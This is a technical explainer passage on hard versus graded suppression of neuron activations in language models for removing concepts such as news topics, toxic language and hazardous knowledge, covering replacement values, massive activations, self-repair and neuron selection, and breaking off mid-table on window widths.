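# Graded and Hard Suppression of Neuron Activations in Language Models

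## What it means to suppress a neuron

Neuron suppression is a way to remove a concept or behaviour from a trained language model without retraining it. Researchers look for the neurons (small numerical units) whose output correlates with the concept, then lower or overwrite that output while the model runs. They have tried this on toxic language, hazardous biological knowledge and harmless test concepts such as news topics. It is hard to remove one concept or behaviour without affecting the rest of the model.

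Neuron 2587 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, is active on both business and technology news, so someone who wants the model to lose the first and keep the second cannot simply switch it off. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) recorded the neuron's output on AG-News, a collection of short news reports in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Around the neuron's average output for business news, the reports concern brokerages and company earnings. Towards the top of its business range, they shift towards technology, with Oracle selling database software and Arm buying a chip designer. This is only an illustration, because another language model, Gemini Pro, named the themes after reading ten texts at each point, and the "technology" texts are still partly about money.

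### Neurons, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both blocks add their result to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a running sum:

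vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

That running sum is the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it.

A neuron is one position in a layer's output vector, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. Studies differ in which vector they use. Haider and colleagues took their neurons from the residual stream at the last token, just as the model was about to name the topic. In *Whispering Experts*, a study of toxic language, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) took theirs from the linear layers outside the attention blocks. This choice can affect the results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to subjects, and needed about a hundred times fewer units with the activations inside the MLP than with the MLP's output. They suggest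 this is because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each inner number separately, which encourages single positions to carry their own meaning. Nothing comparable acts on single positions of the residual stream, so a result about one kind of neuron may not hold for the other.

Researchers describe how a neuron behaves on a concept by collecting its activations over many examples of that concept and computing their mean and standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean). If a neuron outputs 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 on five business reports, its mean for business is 10 and its standard deviation is about 1.4. If the same neuron outputs 12, 13 and 14 on three technology reports, an activation of 12 could come from either topic.

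Researchers also need to measure how closely a neuron's activation tracks a concept. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the neuron is more active on a random example with the concept than on a random one without it. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the concept scores 0.5, and one that is always more active on examples with the concept scores 1.

### Why one neuron carries several concepts

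A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must change what the model does with each of those concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if a layer of n neurons responds to many more than n features of the text, each neuron must on average respond to more than one.

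*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two neurons represent three colours. Red has the activations (1, 0), green has (−0.5, 0.87) and blue has (−0.5, −0.87), so the colours point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. Setting the first neuron to zero removes red, as intended, but also changes green to (0, 0.87). A later layer that reads green along its original direction then gets 0.75 instead of 1, and the same happens to blue. Sharing neurons causes few problems until one is suppressed, because in normal use only a few concepts are present at any moment and their signals seldom interfere.

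Several concepts can also share a neuron even when the model has enough neurons to represent them separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two ways this can happen. A model may represent concepts in cleanly separate directions that don't line up with single neurons, so each neuron responds partly to several concepts. Or the random initial weights may lead several concepts to settle on one neuron during training and stay there. The cause makes little difference to suppression, because suppressing a shared neuron weakens all its concepts either way.

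Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how often neurons are shared by listing the 80 neurons of Google's Gemma-2-2B with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech. Around 38% of the neurons on at least one list were on all four. This probably overstates sharing, since a neuron that is highly active on all text makes every list whether or not it carries information about grammar. An older count by Geva and colleagues, described in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

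One response is to work with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is a separate network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of units, called features, with only a few active at once. Features tend to mix concepts less than neurons do, but they still mix them. In Fereidouni and colleagues' count, the shared portion was 38% for neurons and about 18% for features.

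Some recent work finds neurons easier to interpret than the standard account suggests. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee find that neurons are less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, than in dense models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Zeroing all six changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Zeroing any single one of the six also had almost no effect, because the neurons are redundant.

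Switching off one neuron may therefore do little visible harm, even if it carries several concepts. But removing a concept usually requires suppressing many neurons. Haider and colleagues suppressed 30% of the neurons in one layer of Llama, and 50% in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Suppressing that many also affects a good part of the neurons that carry other concepts, including the backups.

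### Hard and graded suppression

Hard suppression replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or the neuron's mean on ordinary text. It is also called ablation, masking or clamping. Graded suppression multiplies the activation by a number between 0 and 1, called the retained fraction. The table shows the effect of each method on two activations of the same neuron, 10 on one token and 4 on another.

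| Operation | 10 becomes | 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Hard: set to the neuron's mean on ordinary text, say 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Graded: retained fraction 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Graded: retained fraction 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |

After hard suppression, the neuron's output is the same for both tokens, but after graded suppression its output for the first is still two and a half times its output for the second. With this in mind, Suau and colleagues proposed scaling the neurons behind toxic language instead of muting them. Graded suppression can still be strong. For example, a retained fraction of 0.1 takes the activation from 10 to 1, which is lower than if it were replaced with a mean of 2. At a retained fraction of 0, scaling is the same as zeroing.

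Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, and "clamping" and "clamp strength" cause most of the confusion. "Clamping" can mean setting an activation to a value other than zero. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) clamps an SAE feature to values from 0 down to −200, and the negative values push against the concept as well as removing it. In one method from *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), activity in the features for the unwanted knowledge triggers a clamp on a different feature associated with refusing to answer. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) uses "clamp strength" for the size of the push. All of these count as hard suppression because the new value does not depend on the old one, but readers need to check what the new value is and when it applies.

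"Dampening factor" is a worse term because a lower factor means more dampening. In Suau and colleagues' formula, the factor multiplies the activation, and Fereidouni and colleagues' "damping factor" works the same way. Haider and colleagues' "maximum dampening factor" of 0.5 applies where their method dampens least. "Retained fraction" is clearer, whatever a paper calls the multiplier, because 0 means the activation is removed and 1 means it is unchanged.

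### Measuring the removal and the damage

Tests of suppression need one measure of success and several of harm. The target concept is the one to be removed, and the auxiliary concepts are the others in the same dataset, which should survive. The drop in target accuracy measures how much worse the model has become at recognising the target concept, and should be large. One measure of harm is the drop in auxiliary accuracy, which is calculated the same way for the auxiliary concepts and should be small.

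Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts each next token in ordinary text, usually Wikipedia, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of school, university and professional subjects.

One of Haider and colleagues' experiments has a figure for each. They zeroed Llama's selected neurons on every input (whole-neuron masking), targeting each of the four news topics in turn. They used only reports that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%.

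| Yardstick | Before | After whole-neuron masking |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 100% | 7% |
| Auxiliary accuracy | 100% | 34% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| MMLU | 53% | 51% |

The removal worked, but it also left the masked model hardly able to sort the other topics, where guessing among four labels would give 25% accuracy. MMLU fell by only two points. The removal would therefore look clean to someone who checked only MMLU, even though it failed on the auxiliary concepts. A claim that a method "preserves capability" means little unless the reader knows which of these measures it is based on.

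Fereidouni and colleagues combine the first two by subtracting the auxiliary drop from the target drop. The difference is useful for ranking methods, but it doesn't show how large either drop was. Whole-neuron masking scores 93 − 66 = 27 points here, and a method with a target drop of 27 points and no auxiliary drop would score the same.

### Three choices behind one comparison

The argument for graded suppression is that it harms the model's other capabilities less. An experiment could test whether scaling activations down reduces general capability less than setting them to a fixed value, when both methods remove the target equally. Removal has to be matched because a retained fraction of 0.99 would barely change perplexity and MMLU scores, but would also leave the target almost intact.

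Published comparisons often change several things at once, and it helps to pull apart three choices that go into any method.

Hard and graded suppression differ in the target value for the neuron's activation. This value may be zero, a mean, a negative number, or a fraction of the original activation.

Either kind of suppression can change a neuron's activation on every input or only on some. Haider and colleagues tried zeroing, halving and mean replacement. They applied each method to the selected neurons in two ways, either on every input or only when the activation fell within its typical range for the target concept. If scaling activations on some inputs works better than zeroing them on every input, the advantage may come from changing fewer activations rather than from scaling them.

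Strength is the total amount by which the activations change. Suppose a thousand neurons each have an activation of 10. Zeroing them removes 10,000 units of activation, and halving them removes 5,000. If the halved model predicts text better, the reason may be that its activations changed half as much. A fairer test would halve two thousand such neurons, or adjust both methods until they lower target accuracy by the same amount, before comparing the harm. Suau and colleagues' argument for scaling supports this kind of comparison, since they expected scaling to let them act on more neurons before the model broke down.

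Haider and colleagues' adaptive dampening differs from whole-neuron masking in value, reach and strength. It scales activations instead of fixing them, leaves those outside the target's usual range unchanged, and keeps half of the signal at the edges of that range. Because all three differ, we cannot conclude from a better score than masking's that softness was the cause.

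## Why a hard cut damages the rest of the model and a partial cut can do less

Training fits each layer of a language model to the activations that earlier layers normally produce. When researchers overwrite one of these activations, the later layers compute with the replacement value. The damage comes partly from losing the information in the original activation and partly from the replacement value itself.

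### What later layers receive instead

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four common replacement values. The table shows them for an imaginary neuron that outputs 10 on a business report and averages 2 on ordinary text.

| Replacement | New output | Where the value comes from | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Set directly | The neuron may never output zero in normal use |
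| Mean | 2 | The neuron's average over many texts | It may fit badly with what other neurons output on this text |
| Noise | 7, say | The same report with random noise added | It keeps some information about the report |
| Resampled value | 0.5, say | A different text, such as a recipe | It carries information about the wrong text |

McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling because the model actually produces the resampled values, whereas zeros are usually unlike anything that occurred during training. The effect varies a lot with the text that supplies the value, so they averaged it over 15 alternatives.

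Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current text. Spoofing gives the model false information, so it treats the text as a different one, or as unlike any text it trained on. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is removed, the classifier should give each answer a probability of one half. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer with full confidence.

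They then searched for the least harmful constant, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences that mention two people and stop just before one of the names is repeated. They suppressed one attention head (a part of an attention block) or one MLP block at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. All four replacements delete the same information, so the extra damage must come from spoofing, which on this measure accounts for about nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing.

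This result weakens the case against hard suppression, because replacing an activation with a better-chosen constant is just as hard a cut and avoids much of the harm. However, Li and Janson tested whole heads and blocks in a small, old model on one narrow task, and they tuned each constant to preserve that task. Someone removing a concept would have to tune the constant on text without that concept, or it might help the concept survive.

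The mean is the best constant replacement for an activation when the model's output changes linearly with that activation and the measure of harm is squared distance. Later layers are far from linear, so even the mean can distort their outputs.

### Massive activations

The choice between zero and the mean matters most for a few extreme values that Sun, Chen and colleagues described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In one layer of Llama-2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in the residual stream, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,000, while the median is around 0.2. The massive activations appear on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly vary from one text to another.

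Setting these four activations to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses massive activations as constants and depends on their size, not their small variations.

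Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and found that this fragility depends on the model. The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
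| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models break. Anyone who zeroes positions in the residual stream should therefore check whether the selection includes a massive activation. If it does, a huge rise in perplexity may be unrelated to the target concept.

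Massive activations affect the model partly through attention. The tokens that carry them become attention sinks, which receive most of the other tokens' attention despite carrying little meaning. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) weakened the sink without removing it by masking some positions in the input to the attention blocks. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B then scored 54.3% instead of 53.8% on MMLU, and 87.5% instead of 86.7% on a set of science questions. They argue that moderately weakening the sink works better than eliminating it. The gains are small. They also came from masking a few positions rather than scaling many, so a partial effect on the model does not require graded suppression.

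### Why several small cuts can cost less than one large one

The main argument for graded suppression is derived from a few assumptions rather than from experiments. The size of a cut, s, is the fraction of a neuron's activation that it removes, so zeroing a neuron is a cut of 1 and halving its activation is a cut of 0.5.

A neuron's activation inside an MLP affects the rest of the model only through the neuron's outgoing weights, so halving the activation on every token has the same effect as halving those weights. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict ordinary text well. If slightly smaller or larger weights had given better predictions, training would have moved them in that direction. The model is therefore near a minimum of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces.

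A curve is almost flat near its minimum and rises with the square of the distance from it. A small cut of size s therefore does roughly c × s² of damage to the rest of the model, where c depends on how much the model uses the neuron on ordinary text.

Training minimizes the loss on text as a whole, not how strongly the model expresses the target concept, so that strength generally has a nonzero slope at the minimum. A small cut of size s therefore weakens the concept by roughly u × s, where u is the neuron's usefulness for removing it. Halving the cut halves this effect but reduces the damage to the rest of the model to a quarter.

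Suppose two neurons each have a damage coefficient of 1 and a usefulness of 1, and removing the concept takes a total cut of 1. Zeroing one neuron causes damage of 1² = 1, while halving both causes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With n such neurons, cutting each by 1/n causes total damage of only 1/n.

If the neurons differ, the least damaging way to reach a given effect cuts some of them more than others. Enlarging a neuron's cut s slightly adds 2cs to the damage and u to the effect, per unit of cut, so a little more effect adds damage at a rate of 2cs/u. If this rate were higher for one neuron than for another, cutting the first less and the second more would give the same effect with less damage. The rate is therefore the same for every neuron when the damage is lowest, which makes each cut proportional to u/c, the neuron's usefulness divided by its damage coefficient.

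For example, suppose neuron A is twice as useful as neuron B, both have a damage value of 1, and the required effect is 2.

| Plan | Cut to A | Cut to B | Effect on target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero A only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cut both equally | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Cut in proportion to usefulness divided by cost | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

AurA, Suau and colleagues' method for reducing toxic language, weakens neurons in proportion to how well they detect toxicity, which resembles this rule with equal costs.

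The rule leads to hard suppression when a neuron carries the target and almost nothing else. Suppressing that neuron does almost no damage to the rest of the model, so the formula gives the largest possible cut. A cut above 1 would reverse the neuron's sign, so with scaling alone the best choice is to zero it.

The reduction in damage also depends on spreading the cut over more neurons. In the first example, halving both neurons has a real advantage over zeroing one. Halving both also does less damage than zeroing both, but partly because it removes less of the target.

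### Evidence from steering

The closest published results concern steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on both the gain in the wanted behaviour and the loss of general ability. Within a limited range, the wanted behaviour grows in proportion to the vector's length, while the chance of answering unrelated questions correctly falls with the square of that length. In Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 reversed the model's average behaviour, and MMLU performance fell only moderately. The proof assumes that steering adds random noise to unrelated answers.

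In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and proved that, for steering strengths near zero, its loss rises with the square of the strength. They also measured the loss of real language models on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shaped curve around zero.

Both results fit the derivation, but neither involves multiplying neurons by a retained fraction. The square law may also fail for individual abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated measures, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. A linear term would produce this pattern. The model's loss can be at a minimum over all text combined and still have a nonzero slope on one test, so a small cut may harm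 a particular auxiliary concept roughly in proportion to its size.

### Where the argument fails

The first step of the derivation holds only if the activation is scaled by the same factor at every value and on every token. No change to a neuron's outgoing weights can reproduce a cut that halves its activation only within a certain range or only on the last token, so training doesn't guarantee that the loss is flat for such a cut. The step is also less reliable in the residual stream, where later layers add to the same position. The derivation therefore doesn't strictly cover Haider and colleagues' adaptive dampening, which works in the residual stream and only inside an activation window.

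Another problem is that the square law describes only small changes. Halving a neuron is already a large change, and zeroing it is the largest that scaling allows. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments, the loss levelled off at high strengths, when the steering vector had swamped the prompt and the prompt no longer affected the output. Other effects have a threshold. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single channel that controls massive activations and has a normal value of 8.81. The first token received about 89% of the attention at every setting down to −2.5, but only about 46% at −7.5 and below. Where there is a threshold, a cut does almost no damage until it reaches that point, and then the damage rises sharply.

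The sums above also assume that the neurons' side effects are independent. If they overlap, the damage from cutting two equal neurons by fractions s₁ and s₂ becomes s₁² + s₂² + 2k × s₁ × s₂, where k is 0 when the side effects are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Halving both neurons then does 0.5 + 0.5k damage. At k = 1 this is 1, the same as zeroing one of them, so the partial cut has no advantage. Spreading the same total cut over more neurons doesn't solve the problem. At k = 0.5, the damage is 0.75 with two neurons and still about 0.5 with a hundred.

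Neurons that researchers select for the same concept probably overlap in function. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six redundant neurons for the word "an", and the harm came from cutting them together.

Scaling is also a poor choice for neurons whose mean activation is far from zero. In Sun and colleagues' measurements of Llama-2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Halving it (a graded edit) changes it by about 1,280, while setting it to its mean (a hard edit) typically changes it by about 141, roughly nine times less.

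One remedy is to scale the activation towards its mean instead of towards zero:

new activation = retained fraction × old activation + (1 − retained fraction) × mean

Mixing a neuron's activation with its mean keeps some of the variation and leaves the neuron's average unchanged. Li and Janson use this kind of mixture, with a constant they choose instead of the mean, when they search for the parts of a model that a task needs.

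Normalisation can undo a cut altogether. Before a block reads the residual stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Apart from some learned weights, this changes the vector's length but not its direction. For example, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Halving both numbers first gives the same result, so the next block receives the same input as it would without the cut.

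If only the first number is halved, the result is (0.50, 1.32). The suppressed neuron keeps 59% of its signal instead of the intended 50%, and the untouched neuron gains 17%. So in the residual stream, the retained fraction is not exactly the fraction of the signal that reaches the next block, and suppressing one group of neurons amplifies the others. The distortion grows with the suppressed neurons' share of the vector's size, so it can be extreme for massive activations, which make up most of the size of their token's vector.

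### What scaling keeps

Setting a neuron to a fixed value erases all the variation in its activations. Scaling the activations down by a constant factor removes no information, because the scaling can be reversed. If they were halved, doubling them restores the original values, apart from rounding. The scaling only weakens the signal to later layers, whose weights were trained on activations of the original size.

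Graded suppression helps the auxiliary concepts that share the neuron because it preserves the differences between their activations. For the same reason, the target concept may stay recoverable. Further training could enlarge the weights that read the neuron, or someone with access to the model could scale them up by hand. Graded suppression may therefore be enough to make a model less toxic in normal use, but it gives much weaker protection when hazardous knowledge must be kept from a person who can edit the weights.

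Partial suppression is not always reversible if the fraction it retains varies with the activation, because two different activations can be scaled to the same value. Hard suppression erases information only from the neurons it acts on. Other neurons may still carry the concept, and later layers may restore its effect.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation, which they call the Hydra effect. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with resampled values and recorded how much every other layer contributed to the model's top answer.

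Suppressing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the answer's lost score. An earlier explanation for this self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. This model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

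Self-repair makes the results of suppression harder to interpret. A small drop in performance doesn't show that the suppressed part was unimportant, and a target concept can partly return through unsuppressed layers. Whether graded suppression causes less repair is unknown. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation at middle layers was roughly proportional to the suppressed layer's contribution. If the same holds for partial cuts, a half cut would lose the same share of its effect as a full one, and neither method would have an advantage. They replaced the output of whole layers, so applying their result to single neurons is a guess.

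### Staying among natural activations

A new value can be normal for one neuron but unusual in combination with the values of others. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, so that half of all texts produce (10, 10) and the other half (0, 0). On a text that produces (10, 10), zeroing the first neuron gives (0, 10), a combination that never occurs in the unmodified model. Halving the first neuron or replacing it with its mean gives (5, 10), which never occurs either. Halving both gives (5, 5), which at least lies between two combinations that do occur. Later layers receive the whole pattern, so a partial cut to one neuron can be as unnatural as a hard one.

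Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, turn this concern into a hypothesis. If two edits remove a concept equally well, the one that keeps the activation vector among those that natural text produces should do less harm to other concepts. Their method, also called MANCE, edits each vector in small steps:

1. It trains a small classifier to detect the target concept and finds the change to the vector that most affects the classifier's prediction.
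2. It finds the nearest vectors from natural text and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. It keeps only the part of the change that lies along those directions.
4. It limits the step to a fraction of the distance to these neighbours, then repeats the process.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings, of which 80 used images. The other 39 combined 13 language models with three target concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. Each target had a control concept that the method should preserve, such as a person's profession when the target was gender. They measured leakage as the number of percentage points by which a newly trained classifier could still beat guessing when predicting the target. They also set limits on how far accuracy on the control concept could fall.

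The table compares the strongest version of MANCE with a variant without the constraint. Both first remove simpler statistical traces of the concept. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 39 text settings stayed within the limit.

| Largest loss allowed on the control concept | Leakage with the constraint | Leakage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
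| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

Each average covers only the settings where the variant stayed within the limit. This makes the unconstrained variant look better than it should at the strictest limit, which it met in only about half of the settings. The experiment also shows that a removal that seems thorough can leave information behind. LEACE, an older method that removes the traces a linear classifier could use, left about 18 points of leakage to a nonlinear classifier.

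The gap between the two variants is large, but the constraint on direction may not explain all of it. The unconstrained variant also drops the separate limit on each vector's step and uses one step setting for every vector, equal to MANCE's average. This setting is a multiplier that MANCE applies to the part of the vector that lies along the direction of the edit, and MANCE tends to use a larger multiplier where that part is small. The two variants can therefore have the same average multiplier but move vectors different distances, and some of the extra damage may come from longer steps.

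Avitan and colleagues measured both removal and harm with classifiers trained on the edited vectors, and did not test how a language model continues from those vectors. MANCE also moves whole vectors instead of scaling chosen neurons. Its results support keeping edits close to natural activations, and setting a neuron to a well-chosen constant may do that better than keeping a fraction of its activation.

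## Choosing where to act: which neurons, which values and which inputs

The damage from suppression depends on how many activations change, as well as on the values that replace them. Haider and colleagues limit that number in two ways. They choose a share of the neurons in one layer, and they change a chosen neuron only when its activation is typical of the target concept. Their procedure has five steps:

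1. Run labelled examples of the target concept through the model and record every neuron's activation at one layer, on the token where the model is about to name the concept.
2. Rank the neurons by the average size of their activation on these examples, ignoring its sign.
3. Keep the top share, which is 30% for Llama-3.2-3B and 50% for GPT-2 and BERT (an older model that classifies text).
4. Compute each kept neuron's mean and standard deviation on the same examples.
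5. While the model runs, change a kept neuron's activation only if it lies within 2.5 standard deviations of that mean.

The simplest version, range masking, sets the activation to zero inside this window. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, the rule is:

- new activation = 0, if μ − 2.5σ ≤ old activation ≤ μ + 2.5σ
- new activation = old activation, otherwise

The example neuron has a mean activation of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.4 on business reports, so the window runs from about 6.5 to 13.5 and every business activation becomes zero. Of its three technology activations (12, 13 and 14), only the 14 is outside the window and keeps its value.

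The edges of the window are sharp. An activation of 13.5 becomes 0 while one of 13.6 stays at 13.6, so a tiny difference in activation between two texts can become a large one. Adaptive dampening makes this jump smaller. An activation of 20 on a business report would also be left unchanged, although the neuron is presumably responding to business content. Such cases should be rare, since a window of this width covers 98.76% of a normal distribution.

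### Ranking the neurons

Haider and colleagues compared their ranking with two others. The first ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear classifier trained to tell the concepts apart. The second ranks them by how far their mean activation differs between concepts. They tested the rankings on Emotions, a dataset of short messages labelled with six feelings. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing the top 30% of neurons under each ranking.

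| Ranking | GPT-2: target | GPT-2: auxiliary | Llama: target | Llama: auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | 74 | 10 | 81 | 51 |
| Difference between means | 52 | 9 | 75 | 75 |
| Classifier weights | 5 | 2 | 18 | 17 |

Selecting neurons by their classifier weights identifies those useful to the classifier, but the model's later layers may rely on others. A neuron with small activations also needs a large weight to affect the classifier's output much, and zeroing a small activation changes little in the model.

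In Llama, ranking neurons by differences harmed the other emotions as much as the target. This is probably because the formula adds up the differences between every pair of concepts. It therefore finds neurons that separate emotions in general, without favoring those that single out the target.

Selecting neurons by average activation size removed the target concept best, so Haider and colleagues used it for most of their experiments. But size doesn't reliably show whether a neuron is specific to a concept. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, while two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%. Some of the shared neurons are probably active on all text, and zeroing those harms the model's performance on all text.

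In a later test on pronouns, ranking neurons by size did more harm beyond the target pronoun than ranking them by differences. Haider and colleagues collected passages that stop just before a word such as "he" or "they", and zeroed the top 20% of Llama's neurons for each pronoun. Ranking by size lowered accuracy by 79 points on the target pronoun and 35 on the others, and raised perplexity by 8.9. Ranking by differences lowered accuracy by 73 and 24 points, and raised perplexity by only 2.0. The researchers switched to differences for all their tests on fine-grained concepts. Neither ranking is better in every case, so it is worth trying both on held-out examples before comparing suppression methods.

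### Whether each concept has its own range

A mean and a standard deviation describe a set of activations well if the activations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Haider and colleagues checked whether they do for each neuron and concept in Llama, on five datasets.

| Measure | Normal distribution | Llama, across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Average skewness (lopsidedness) | 0 | −0.003 to 0.007 |
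| Average kurtosis (weight of extreme values) | 3 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| Neurons that pass the 10% test | 100% | 91% to nearly 100% |

The 10% test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the share of a neuron's activations below each value with the share expected under a normal distribution. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, and a neuron passes if this gap is at most ten percentage points.

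This test is lenient. A flat distribution, in which every value between two limits is equally likely, would pass with a largest gap of about six points. The kurtosis figures rule that shape out, since a flat distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8. The skewness averages are less informative, because left-skewed and right-skewed neurons could cancel out. Together, the figures suggest bell-shaped activations with somewhat more extreme values than a normal distribution has, which is close enough to normal for setting a window.

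How well the window separates one concept from another depends on how much their curves overlap, not on whether the curves are normal. Two concepts could have identical bell curves on the same neuron and pass every check in the table. Haider and colleagues also measured overlap, using AUROC to compare each pair of concepts. DBPedia-14 is a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, such as companies and artists.

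| Model | Dataset | Comparisons with under 25% overlap | Comparisons with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.90% | 3.76% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.11% | 11.83% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.70% | 9.38% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 21.95% | 25.87% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 26.75% | 23.67% |
| Llama | AG-News | 17.93% | 28.09% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.41% | 41.74% |

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, which is fair for BERT on encyclopedia entries but wrong for Llama on emotions, where 41.74% of comparisons overlap by more than three-quarters and hardly any by less than a quarter. BERT and GPT-2 had extra training on each classification task, which may have pushed the concepts apart. Llama, which showed the least separation, had no such training and worked from a few examples in its prompt. This makes it closer to the general-purpose models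 from which people want to remove concepts.

A window this wide captures too many of the auxiliary concept's activations when the two concepts are only moderately separated. The table shows how many fall inside the target's window, assuming the neuron's activations for both concepts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | AUROC | Auxiliary activations within ±2.5 | Auxiliary activations within ±1 |
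|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 93% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 69% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 31% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 7% | 0.1% |

Range masking would zero a neuron with an AUROC of 0.92 on more than two-thirds of auxiliary examples, even though such a neuron is a good detector by most standards. Narrowing the window to one standard deviation lowers that share to 16%, but the window then excludes 32% of the target's activations.

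Fereidouni and colleagues found that removing a concept tends to be more selective when the activation distributions for different concepts are further apart. They measured this separation in the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they are fully separate. Across models and datasets, the distance correlated at 0.77 with the selectivity of methods that take the activation's distribution into account, and at 0.66 with the selectivity of masking whole neurons. Gemma's neurons scored between 0.31 and 0.41, and the features of one large SAE scored between 0.45 and 0.71. Because the data include both neurons and SAE features, other differences between them may explain some of the correlation.

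### How wide to make the window

Haider and colleagues chose a width of 2.5 standard deviations after testing widths from 0.3 to 4.5 on GPT-2 with AG-News. In the table, confidence is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

| Standard deviations either side of the mean | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Auxiliary confidence |
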